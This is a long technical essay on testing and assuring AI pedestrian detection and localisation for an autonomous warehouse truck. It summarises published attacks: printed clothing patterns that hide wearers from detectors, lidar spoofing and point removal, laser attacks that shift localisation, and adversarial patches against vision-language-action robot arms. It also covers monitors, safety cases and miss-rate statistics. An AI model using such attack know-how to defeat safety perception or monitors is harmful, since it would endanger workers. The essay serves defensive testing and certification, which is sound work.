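Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) that a printed square about 40 centimetres wide, held in front of the body, could hide people from YOLOv2, then a widely used object detector. Making such a pattern work on clothing is harder because fabric folds as the wearer moves. For *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues designed a pattern that allowed for these folds and filmed people walking in the printed shirt. The detector missed the wearer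 in 57 per cent of video frames, compared with 74 per cent when the researchers inserted the pattern digitally and 18 per cent for an earlier printed design.

The gap between 74 and 57 per cent is a good reason to test with real fabric. Both experiments used a general-purpose detector that is now old, and neither involved a robot. They show that wearable patterns can work, but not how well they would work against the detector on a truck sold in 2027.

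Trucks should also be judged by misses per encounter rather than per frame, because a truck has nine images in which to detect a person who steps out three metres ahead. If the shirt hides its wearer in 57 per cent of images independently, and one detection is enough to stop, the truck misses the wearer in 0.6 per cent of encounters. That rises to 5 per cent if the software requires two detections, and to 57 per cent if the shirt works in either all nine images or none. As with ordinary misses, the true rate may be closer to 57 per cent, but even 0.6 per cent is about 60,000 times the truck's target for ordinary encounters.

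A useful test would repeat the staged walks from behind the rack in a plain jacket, in a jacket with an ordinary bold print, and in one with a pattern optimised against this detector. The ordinary print is the control. If the detector misses both printed jackets equally often, the problem is its accuracy on patterned clothes in general, not the optimised pattern. The tester would also have to vary distance and angle, because the same square fills a quarter as many pixels at six metres as at three.

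### False and erased laser returns

The truck's safety scanner is a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Other lidars produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, and a second laser of the same wavelength can add false points to it or mask the real ones.

Early attacks on lidar were modest. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that attackers could reliably create at most 200 false points on a Velodyne VLP-16, a common 3D lidar. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an attack that placed a false obstacle two to eight metres ahead of Baidu's Apollo driving system. It also describes an attack that used no laser, in which a specially shaped object on a car's roof hid the whole car from lidar-based detection with 80 per cent success.

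Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues went much further in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024). Their injection attack compromised 99 per cent of the points in an 83-degree sector, around 7,000 points, according to *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025). Their removal attack erased almost all points in an 80-degree sector, and a pedestrian standing there disappeared from the data.

Some newer lidars, including models that Sato and colleagues studied, vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks, reports that these features make it hard to inject a chosen shape, but that Sato and colleagues' removal attack does not need to synchronise with the lidar. Nagata and colleagues think pulse signatures are promising against both injection and removal attacks. However, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point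 Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites earlier experiments and concludes that no existing countermeasure was sufficient to prevent missed pedestrians. A removal attack turns the point cloud into almost pure noise, so software that receives only the points cannot repair it.

These experiments tested 3D lidars for road vehicles, and none tested a certified safety scanner. A protective field has an advantage because a false point inside it only stops the truck, and an attack that scatters noise at random distances would probably put some points inside. This is an inference rather than a test result. The type test for scanners includes interference from a second device of the same design, which is a milder condition than a laser deliberately aimed at the receiver.

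### Attacks on localisation

Localisation software typically shifts and rotates the latest laser scan until it fits the map or the previous scan. Nagata and colleagues investigated in 2025 whether false or missing points could corrupt this estimate on a moving vehicle. Their attacker places a single laser device beside a fixed route. The attacker knows the route and the type of lidar but not the localisation software, and the vehicle navigates by lidar alone. In the outdoor test, the device tracked a small ground vehicle from up to 50 metres away and caused these position errors:

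| Localisation software | Real points erased | False points injected |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The size of the error depended heavily on where the attack was launched from. In simulation, removal attacks caused an average error of 1.1 metres from random spots and 14.1 metres from the spot the researchers' method selected. The estimate stayed accurate where buildings surrounded the vehicle, because the points outside the attacked sector were enough for a good fit. For the outdoor test, the researchers had also limited the lidar's range to 50 metres to create some stretches with few landmarks.

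Despite this evidence, a warehouse full of racks and pillars may not be safe. A year later, in *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) presented an attack that shapes and moves the false points to mislead the matching process. They simulated attacks from 100 positions on each of three courses and counted a position error of three metres or more as a success. The older injection attack succeeded in 22.8 per cent of runs and the new one in 87.2 per cent. They then attacked a real lidar indoors, on a rig built like a mobile robot, and reported nearly 100 per cent success against three localisation programs.

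That last figure comes from running each program 100 times on recorded sensor data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate physical attacks. On the other hand, the researchers' three-metre threshold is lenient towards the programs, because a two-metre error counts as a failed attack even though it would put a truck with half a metre of clearance on each side well outside its lane. The attack also depends on knowing the lidar's scan pattern, and the researchers expect it to be less effective against newer lidars with randomised timing.

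These are the physical experiments closest to the warehouse truck case, but they used a sensor rig and a small research vehicle. None of the experiments' published results came from an industrial truck in operation.

### Models that turn pictures and words into movement

Some newer robot arms run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", directly into movements. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) tested such models by placing a small coloured patch within the camera's view. The patch reduced the share of simulated tasks the robot completed by up to 100 per cent.

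Task success is a poor measure of safety, because an arm that drops the cup or stands still fails the task but harms nobody. The researchers also designed a targeted attack that changes the arm's trajectory, which is much closer to the danger a worker beside the arm faces. If a separate safety controller enforces limits on speed and distance, a manufacturer should test whether the patch can make the arm breach those limits with the controller switched on. Testing the model alone would overstate the danger and miss any fault in the controller.

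### Defences against attackers who know about them

Defences against deliberate attacks have a poor record, mainly because researchers often tested them only against attacks that took no account of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied mainly on making the gradient useless to an attacker's search, which left the underlying weakness in place. When the three researchers adapted their attacks to these seven defences, six failed completely and one failed partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, even though their developers had tried to test them against adapted attacks.

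Filters that reject unusual inputs have the same problem. OWASP's *Threats through use*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, recommends detecting inputs that differ markedly from the training data, but notes that attackers have crafted inputs specifically to get past such filters. A filter would still be useful for the truck, which could slow down when the filter detects an unusual image, though this would cause more unnecessary stops.

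In 2025, Nagata and colleagues suggested defending localisation by combining lidar with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and are unaffected by outside lasers. But their 2026 attack defeated three localisation programs, two of which, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, already use this combination.

Their new defence compares the lidar's estimates of direction and speed with those from inertial sensors or wheel rotations. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the software discards the lidar estimate and navigates by the other sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, 96 per cent of its alarms were correct and it detected 97 per cent of the errors. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew the threshold. Such an attacker might try to shift the estimate slowly enough to stay below it. At 1.5 metres per second, a speed error of 3 per cent adds up to 0.9 metres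 in 20 seconds.

A warehouse truck can brake to a standstill as soon as its sensors disagree, which a car on a motorway cannot do as safely. It can also combine sensors that work on different principles, such as a camera and a laser scanner. A jacket that hides a person from the camera does not affect the scanner, and a laser tuned to the scanner leaves the camera's picture largely intact, so an attacker would have to defeat both at once.

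Adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked images, has held up better than most defences. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers disagree over whether it must reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In a safety function, even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the protection. Suppose adversarial training cuts the success rate of a patterned jacket from 60 to 30 per cent but raises the ordinary miss probability from 1 to 2 in ten million. The truck is then safer only if somebody wears the jacket more than once in three million encounters, which is once every 34 years for each truck.

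### What draft prEN 18282 asks for

The European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, on how to carry out such tests. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports the cybersecurity paragraph of the AI Act's Article 15. It requires the provider to start from the system's circumstances, identify its vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then select measures and tests. It groups measures against adversarial attacks under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

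Its clause on testing separates the decisions that a threat model has to settle. The right-hand column shows how the truck's manufacturer might fill them in:

| Subject in the draft | A possible choice for the truck |
|---|---|
| Identification of relevant attacks | Printed patterns on clothing and on goods; no pixel changes inside the computer |
| Attacker knowledge assumptions | Full knowledge of the network, from a second-hand truck |
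| Test design and execution | Staged encounters at two to six metres, in normal and dim light, with an ordinary print as a control |
| Acceptance criteria | A maximum number of missed encounters, fixed before the test |

The draft also covers "red-team" testing, in which a group plays the attacker and may combine methods, and the events in a system's life that trigger a new test. Retraining a detector would be an obvious trigger, because a pattern optimised against the old weights may no longer be the most effective attack.

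The acceptance criteria are the hard part. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and *Lost in Vagueness* notes that standards under the AI Act should contain concrete, verifiable specifications with testing procedures. But the draft covers adversarial testing in little more than a page, and the acceptance criteria, which apply to every kind of security test, fill only part of another page. That leaves hardly any room for limits on particular attacks, and a standard for all high-risk AI systems, from recruitment software to trucks, could not sensibly set one success rate for all of them. The manufacturer will therefore probably have to choose the figure and defend it.

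If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft also allows the provider to use another and justify this in the technical documentation. Its introduction acknowledges that nobody can eliminate all risks and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack.

Two of its definitions are relevant to the truck. An "adversarial example" contains a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", which describes a faint change of pixels better than the bold print on the jacket. "Model evasion" is broader and includes the jacket, because it covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs.

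The draft is also limited to weaknesses specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose counting a weakness as AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a conventional one. The patterned jacket clearly qualifies, since a laser scanner is unaffected by prints. A laser attack on localisation does not, because the matching programs in the experiments rely on geometry and contain no learned component to replace. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, which deal mainly with computers and networks, so a manufacturer could follow all of them without ever testing its truck against a laser attack. The Machinery Regulation's clause on foreseeable malicious attempts would still apply, but it does not specify how to test for them.

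### Would an intruder bother?

Somebody who wants to hurt people in a warehouse can loosen a rack, damage a forklift's brakes or drive the forklift into them, all without a tracking laser or any knowledge of neural networks. An attack using the patterned jacket looks especially implausible because it endangers the wearer. On this view, the manufacturer would save more people by spending the money for adversarial tests on the problems of dim light and dirty lenses instead.

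Much of this is right, and it rules out some tests. An attacker who can alter pixels inside the truck's computer does not need adversarial examples, so a test that changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels is of little use for judging the threat from any realistic intruder. It may still help developers compare two versions of a network.

The objection is weaker where an attack can be repeated easily or carried out from a distance. A pattern that works on one truck probably works on every truck with the same software, whereas a loosened rack threatens only one aisle. The person wearing the pattern may not be the attacker. A disgruntled supplier could deliver work vests printed with such a pattern, or a worker could wear a shirt designed to confuse surveillance cameras without thinking about its effect on trucks. The laser device in the 2025 experiment worked from up to 50 metres away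 and left no trace on the vehicle, so an investigator would find no apparent reason why the truck had lost its position.

Defenders of adversarial testing sometimes add that it exposes weaknesses that could also cause accidents, which is more plausible for visible patterns than for faint pixel changes. A detector that relies heavily on a plain torso is likely to have trouble detecting a worker in a high-visibility vest covered in logos, and an attack test may reveal this before the detector fails in use. The argument is unconvincing for faint pixel changes because, as the simplified detector showed, chance almost never produces the harmful combination.

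The reasonable amount of testing therefore depends on what the detector does. If a certified scanner stops the truck and the camera only slows it early, clothing printed to fool the camera removes only the early slowdown, and a short test is enough. If the camera can cancel a stop, or is the only device that detects people, the same clothing can disable the whole safety function. The manufacturer of such a design should have to show what happens when someone wears such clothing.

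### A job for safety or for security engineers?

The texts disagree about whether deliberate attacks fall under robustness or cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as assigning accidental causes to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity. They point out that the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts both as cyberthreats. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods, by contrast, treats resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness.

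The classification matters because Article 15 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard for attacks, because the provider has less control over outsiders than over its own product. Article 15 also mentions organisational measures for robustness but not for cybersecurity. A rule that everyone in the aisles wears the same tested vest would be a cheap and effective defence against printed patterns, but on a strict reading it would not help the manufacturer meet the cybersecurity requirement. The scope of prEN 18282 includes both organisational and technical solutions, which seems more sensible.

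Neither safety engineers nor security engineers can do this testing alone. Safety engineers calculate with failure rates, and an attacker has no rate to include in a PFH calculation. Security engineers grade how difficult an attack is, but they cannot determine from that grade whether a position error of 30 centimetres matters in a particular aisle. The security engineer is better placed to choose the attacker and run the search, and the safety engineer to decide beforehand which outcomes count as dangerous. If the jacket then hides its wearer in 5 per cent of encounters, they still have to agree on whether the truck may be sold, and neither discipline has a formula for that decision.

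## The case for a structured safety argument

When there is no formula for deciding whether a truck may be sold, some safety engineers want the manufacturer to write down all the reasoning behind the decision. A safety argument (also called a safety case or assurance case) starts with the claim that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use, then divides that claim into smaller ones until a test, a calculation or a certificate can support each one.

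### Why a single test cannot support the claim

Every kind of evidence depends on an assumption that other evidence has to support. For example, a measured miss probability applies to the warehouse only if the test encounters resembled those there, and relying on a scanner's certificate assumes that the protective field is long enough.

Components can also pass every test separately and still fail together. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) gives examples from an analysis of warehouse robots at Amazon Robotics. In one scenario, a fleet grows from the planned 20 robots to 50, and the system's delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no part is faulty. With that added delay, the warehouse truck would travel another 24 centimetres before braking at 1.5 metres per second. In another scenario, a passing robot blocks the lidar's view for 67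 milliseconds while a person walks into the blind spot. Testing the detector on stored images would reveal neither problem.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, sets out the best-known method for learned components. It combines a development process with reusable argument patterns. In the United States, UL 4600 applies structured safety arguments to products that operate without human supervision, mainly road vehicles. UL (formerly Underwriters Laboratories) developed the standard with the engineer Philip Koopman, who told Mobility Engineering, "We're not standardizing the product" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). The standard requires claims, arguments and evidence that cover essentially everything relevant to safety.

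ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), written for road vehicles, provides a framework for hazards that arise without any fault. Its term "performance insufficiency" fits a working detector that misses a crouching man. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the method aims to reduce the number of dangerous situations that nobody has anticipated. *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles* (2025) adapts the method to driverless mining trucks, and an ISO committee draft adapts it to earth-moving machinery. The draft excludes hardware faults, cybersecurity and machines that keep learning in service, so a manufacturer would still need a wider argument to connect these topics.

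ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps determine how much the safety argument has to cover. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which applies it to leak prediction, the technical report combines the usage levels with a second scale, the technology class, to decide whether existing risk-reduction methods apply. Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle, and class III covers AI for which no suitable methods are known. At usage level D, the manufacturer mainly has to show that the camera cannot interfere with the scanner. At level A1, where the detector itself triggers the stop, the argument also has to cover the network's training data.

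### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists the notation's six elements. Goals are the claims, strategies explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom. Context fixes the meaning of a claim, for example by stating the operating conditions. Assumptions record what the manufacturer takes for granted, and justifications explain why a step is acceptable.

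In such an argument, the smaller claims make the larger one more credible but do not guarantee it, as *CoDefeater* (2024) points out. A careful argument therefore also includes defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with its rationale, assumptions and likely severity. The record matters most when the manufacturer dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can then check the reasons for dismissing it.

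AMLAS has six stages, which lead from the hazards of the whole machine to the evidence for one component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail. The manufacturer first decides which of the machine's safety requirements the learned component must meet, then turns them into measurable requirements on performance and robustness. The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The fourth covers training, and the fifth uses separate data to verify the trained model. In the sixth, the manufacturer tests the model on the computer that will run it and plans how to monitor it in use. If the fifth stage shows that the truck's detector often misses crouching people in dim light, the developers go back and collect more images of such cases or rewrite the requirement.

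### A fragment for the warehouse truck

Suppose the truck's camera detector may cancel a stop when the scanner has found only a box. One branch of the safety argument could look like this:

| Element | Entry for the truck |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The truck stops for anyone who steps into its path beyond its stopping distance, with fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour |
| Operating conditions | Indoor aisles; 50 to 1,000 lux; up to 1.5 metres per second; at most ten encounters an hour; adults standing, walking or crouching |
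| Requirement on the detector | A miss probability below 6 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the controller and brakes |
| Evidence | Encounters recorded across these conditions, run through the detector on the truck's own computer, with a statistical analysis |
| Doubt | New lamps of a different colour could make the detector miss more people |
| Monitoring | The share of images without a detection in encounters that ended in a stop, with an investigation above 3 per cent |

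The doubt comes from another of Negri's scenarios, in which the colour temperature of the lighting shifts from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin (from neutral white towards blue) and the detector's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months without any alarm. Negri's table of operating conditions and the truck's both give limits for brightness but not for colour. If its lighting changed in the same way, the truck would still be within its stated conditions, but its evidence would be out of date.

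Monitoring could reveal this quickly. Once the truck has stopped for somebody, software can count the images from that encounter in which the detector missed the person. At ten encounters an hour and nine images each, an eight-hour shift yields 720 images. If the miss rate rose from 1.8 to 8.3 per cent, as in Negri's scenario, the count would rise from about 13 to about 60, well above the limit of 22. Images from one encounter resemble each other, so a cautious operator would average over several shifts.

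The count does not measure the miss probability. At the permitted rate, one truck would miss a person about once in 190 years of continuous operation, so the operator cannot wait for misses to accumulate. The count also leaves out encounters in which the detector never found the person. Somebody would have to review recordings of cancelled stops to include those. UL 4600 uses the term "safety performance indicator" for measurements that test a claim in service. According to UL, the third edition, from 2023, defines one preferred form more precisely.

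Some changes call for a new hazard analysis instead of a better threshold. Paterson and colleagues report that clinical use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer exposed a hazard its developers had not identified. The diagnosis could be correct while the accompanying map marked too little of the tissue. A new hazard might also emerge in a warehouse if workers learned that the truck always stopped for them and began stepping out in front of it, which would invalidate the assumption of ten encounters an hour.

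### How a monitor recognises unfamiliar conditions

While the truck is driving, a runtime monitor checks whether the truck can still rely on the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three situations that call for different checks. The truck may have left its operating conditions, for example by driving into an outdoor yard. It may still be within them but encounter something rare in the training data, such as a worker carrying a large panel. Or the training data may have covered the situation, but the network learned it badly.

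In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for each of the three situations and tested them on a detector that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. The first monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, much as a light sensor on the truck could check for 50 lux.

The second calculates the brightness, colour saturation, edge content and entropy (roughly, the amount of irregular detail) of each image and rejects it if any value is extreme compared with the training images. This monitor produces false alarms by design. If each range excludes 1 per cent of ordinary images and the four properties are independent, the monitor rejects 3.9 per cent of them. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every two and a half seconds.

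The third monitor checks values inside the network. During development, the researchers recorded the ranges of these values for correct detections, and the monitor rejects any detection whose values fall outside those ranges. It checks only the boxes that the detector outputs, so it is little help when the detector misses a person completely.

The runway detector made an error on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 test images. All figures in this table are shares of the whole test set:

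| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 per cent | 15.9 per cent |
| Similarity to training images | 4.1 per cent | 15.0 per cent |
| Values inside the network | 4.0 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| All three | 9.7 per cent | 31.1 per cent |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2 per cent of the images, so the combination did only slightly better than chance. The monitor of internal values did better, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. The other two look for unfamiliar inputs, which the detector often handles correctly. Some of the images counted as wrongly rejected were outside the operating conditions, so a cautious designer would want them rejected anyway.

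Deliberately damaged images gave more extreme results. With slight noise, the similarity monitor rejected 99.8 per cent of images, which amounts to switching the detector off. With moderate frosted blur, which resembles a dirty lens cover, the detector made errors on 38.6 per cent of images, and the monitor caught only about one in six of these cases.

Dario and colleagues conclude that so many rejections rule out use in safety-critical systems for now. If the truck slowed from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second for 31 per cent of the time, it would cover a quarter less distance. A monitor might work better in a warehouse, which is more uniform than the approaches to 79 runways, but the manufacturer would have to measure that.

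The design is attractive despite these results because a monitor limits how much of the system needs a high degree of trust, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains. The safety argument then needs evidence that the monitor itself is reliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) includes a monitor in a safety argument for a car approaching a stopped vehicle, but assumes that another monitor detects when the car leaves its operating conditions. In the truck's argument, that assumption would belong on the list of doubts.

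### Published arguments for robots

The most complete public example of an AMLAS argument is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's pedestrian detector for emergency braking, a task similar to the truck's. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of documentation for such a component, from the hazard analysis to the test logs.

Arguments for robots are less complete. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to a goods-delivery vehicle that learns by trial and error, but leaves testing on a physical robot to future work. Negri's proposal is closer to use in an operating warehouse and traces each requirement back to a hazard. It marks all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but the first pilot, with ten robots over 30 days, was still unscheduled in March 2026, so "satisfied" could only mean that the design addressed the requirements.

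Other projects supply rigorous evidence for part of an argument. *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers* (Rafiq, Bishop, Watson and five co-authors, 2026) links hazard analysis to formal models for a tunnel inspection robot. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for a robot that works beside people. The monitor assigns a risk level to each situation and selects a response, and its logic has been verified with the proof checker Lean. The case study runs the monitor through seven situations, including excessive speed and contact force. The proof takes the measured distance and speed as given, so it cannot show that a camera measured them correctly.

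*Safe-ROS* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit. It adds a formally verified safety function to a nuclear inspection robot and examines one requirement, that the robot stop when it comes too close to an obstacle. The paper states that it still lacks a full safety argument, including safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance. The safety function also ran on the same hardware as the software it supervised, so one computer fault could have disabled both.

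These are the developers' own assessments. Independent reviewers have published few findings on robot safety arguments, so it is hard to judge how well the approach works outside the teams that promote it.

### Who writes the argument and who judges it

The manufacturer chooses the claims and evidence, and has an interest in the conclusion. *CoDefeater* warns that trying only to prove a claim invites confirmation bias. It cites the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that those involved in the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

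Recording doubts is the usual remedy, but the manufacturer also chooses which doubts to record. *Defeater Cards* describes trivial doubts that serve only to inflate confidence once answered. A better safeguard is to have people who did not develop the detector look for doubts and run the final tests. Hodge and colleagues require independent testers before deployment. Selective evidence is also a problem without a structured argument, since a manufacturer can just as easily choose favourable test images. With a written argument, the manufacturer must at least claim that the images were representative, and an assessor can dispute that claim.

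Assessors may disagree about the same safety argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic procedure, reviewers' varying expertise can make the search for doubts superficial. Conventional methods also depend partly on judgement. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that safety standards let engineers reach the same safety integrity level with different combinations of measures. But two engineers who calculate a PFH from the same parts and formulas should get the same number, while two assessors can read the same argument about training data and reach opposite conclusions.

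### The missing number

A long, orderly argument can make it hard to notice that nobody has decided how many misses are acceptable. UL says that UL 4600 defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable risk levels. Negri proposes a hazard detection rate of at least 98 per cent over 50,000 scenarios. If that rate applied to the truck's encounters, the detector would miss a person every five hours. Negri's robot also has a simple proximity check that may stop it when the detector fails, but the proposal does not give the rate at which both fail together.

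In the York group's own example, a detector can pass the final test without meeting one of the requirements that test was derived from. Paterson and colleagues derive requirements for a stop-sign detector. They suggest starting from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, but never choose one. They then require the detector to find a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of images, and convert this and two other requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed one sign in ten, in every image of those signs, would score 0.90 and pass, despite violating the 95 per cent requirement.

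AMLAS does require a justification that the final score satisfies the original requirements, and a reviewer who checked that step would find the mismatch. The group also lists the choice of precise metrics among its open questions. A manufacturer can also add its own limit. Gleirscher and colleagues cite UL 4600 as guidance for their driverless freight trains but also set a tolerable hazard rate, which ruled out a single learned detector.

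## Can tests show that misses are rare enough?

A manufacturer that sets a limit on how often its detector may miss a person still has to show that the detector stays within that limit. For the truck at PL d, the limit is one miss in ten million encounters. The most direct evidence is a count of misses over many encounters, and a lower limit requires more encounters.

### Thirty million encounters without a miss

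Suppose a detector misses each person with probability p, regardless of what happened in other encounters. Its chance of getting through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is at most 5 per cent and the detector still misses nobody, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true miss probability is below p. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a truck with ten encounters an hour, running day and night.

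| Rating | Highest miss probability | Encounters without a miss | One truck | 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 114 years | 42 days |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

The test takes just as long in a busier warehouse. With sixty encounters an hour, the truck collects them six times as fast, but the limit on misses per encounter is also six times as strict. The test always takes 3 divided by the hourly limit, which is 3 million hours for PL d.

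A detector that only just meets the target has a 95 per cent chance of failing this test by missing at least one person in 30 million encounters. A detector ten times better passes about three times out of four. To be 95 per cent sure of passing, a manufacturer would need a detector that misses about one person in 580 million.

### What a single miss changes

If the detector misses one person, the tester has to calculate the chance of seeing at most one miss. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), a paper on automated driving, gives the general formula. For the truck, the required number of encounters rises from 30 million to 47 million with one miss and 63 million with two. A tester who stops at 30 million with one miss can claim only that the miss probability is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

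The tester must choose the length of the test beforehand. If the tester plans for 30 million encounters but extends the test to 47 million after a miss, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent, and further extensions would raise it again.

Developers will also want to retrain a detector that has missed someone, but the retrained network is, strictly speaking, a new detector with no record. Even if the detector missed no one, a manufacturer that updated the software of 1,000 trucks every three months would collect only 22 million encounters per version, too few for PL d. Some statistical methods carry evidence over from one version to the next, but developers who use them have to argue that the new version is no worse.

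### An argument from aircraft software

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

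Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that if an observer with no prior opinion sees software run for some period without failure, the observer should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failure. If 1,000 trucks completed their 125 days without a miss, this observer would put the chance of at least one miss in the next 125 days at 50 per cent.

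The truck's target may still be reachable despite these papers. Butler and Finelli used "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and PL d allows a rate ten times as high. They also assumed that nobody could afford to test more than about ten copies of an aircraft computer, whereas a truck manufacturer may have thousands of trucks in service. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because they thought it absurd to apply one limit to all systems.

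A large manufacturer could therefore collect 30 million encounters from trucks already at work, but a newcomer could not do so before selling its first truck. The general functional safety standard IEC 61508 does not resolve this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at the highest safety level, while another acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

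### Two detectors instead of one

A second detector could greatly shorten the test if either detector can stop the truck. If the two fail independently, and each has a miss probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, the pair misses one person in ten million. Showing that each detector achieves this takes about 9,500 encounters, or 11,700 for 95 per cent confidence in both results together. One truck could collect those in seven weeks.

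If one detector also misses 2 per cent of the people the other misses, the pair misses about 6 in every million people, some sixty times the target. The short test would probably not reveal this, because there is a 94 per cent chance that no shared miss occurs in 9,500 encounters. Butler and Finelli described the same mistake, in which engineers test for 100 years, see no coincident error and wrongly conclude that their programs fail independently.

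Gottschalk and colleagues give an approximation for two detectors with the same miss probability p and a correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both miss) ≈ ρ · p + p²

When misses are rare, ρ is roughly the share of one detector's misses that the other repeats beyond mere chance.

| Correlation | Pair's miss probability if each misses 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Encounters each detector needs for the pair to meet the target |
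|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁷ | 9,500 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 300,000 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 600,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 million |

Small experiments suggest that the last row is the most realistic for two networks that share a camera. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to classify tiny pictures of letters, animals and machines, and measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation, while using a different architecture barely changed it. The networks misclassified about 10 to 30 per cent of pictures, so the figures may not hold for detectors that rarely fail.

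The detectors' misses are likely to be somewhat correlated because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explained for conventional programs. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters are hard, each detector misses 3.2 per cent of the people in them, and neither misses anyone else. Each detector then meets the required average miss rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. But the pair misses one person in 100,000, which is 100 times the target, even though the two err independently within the hard encounters. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

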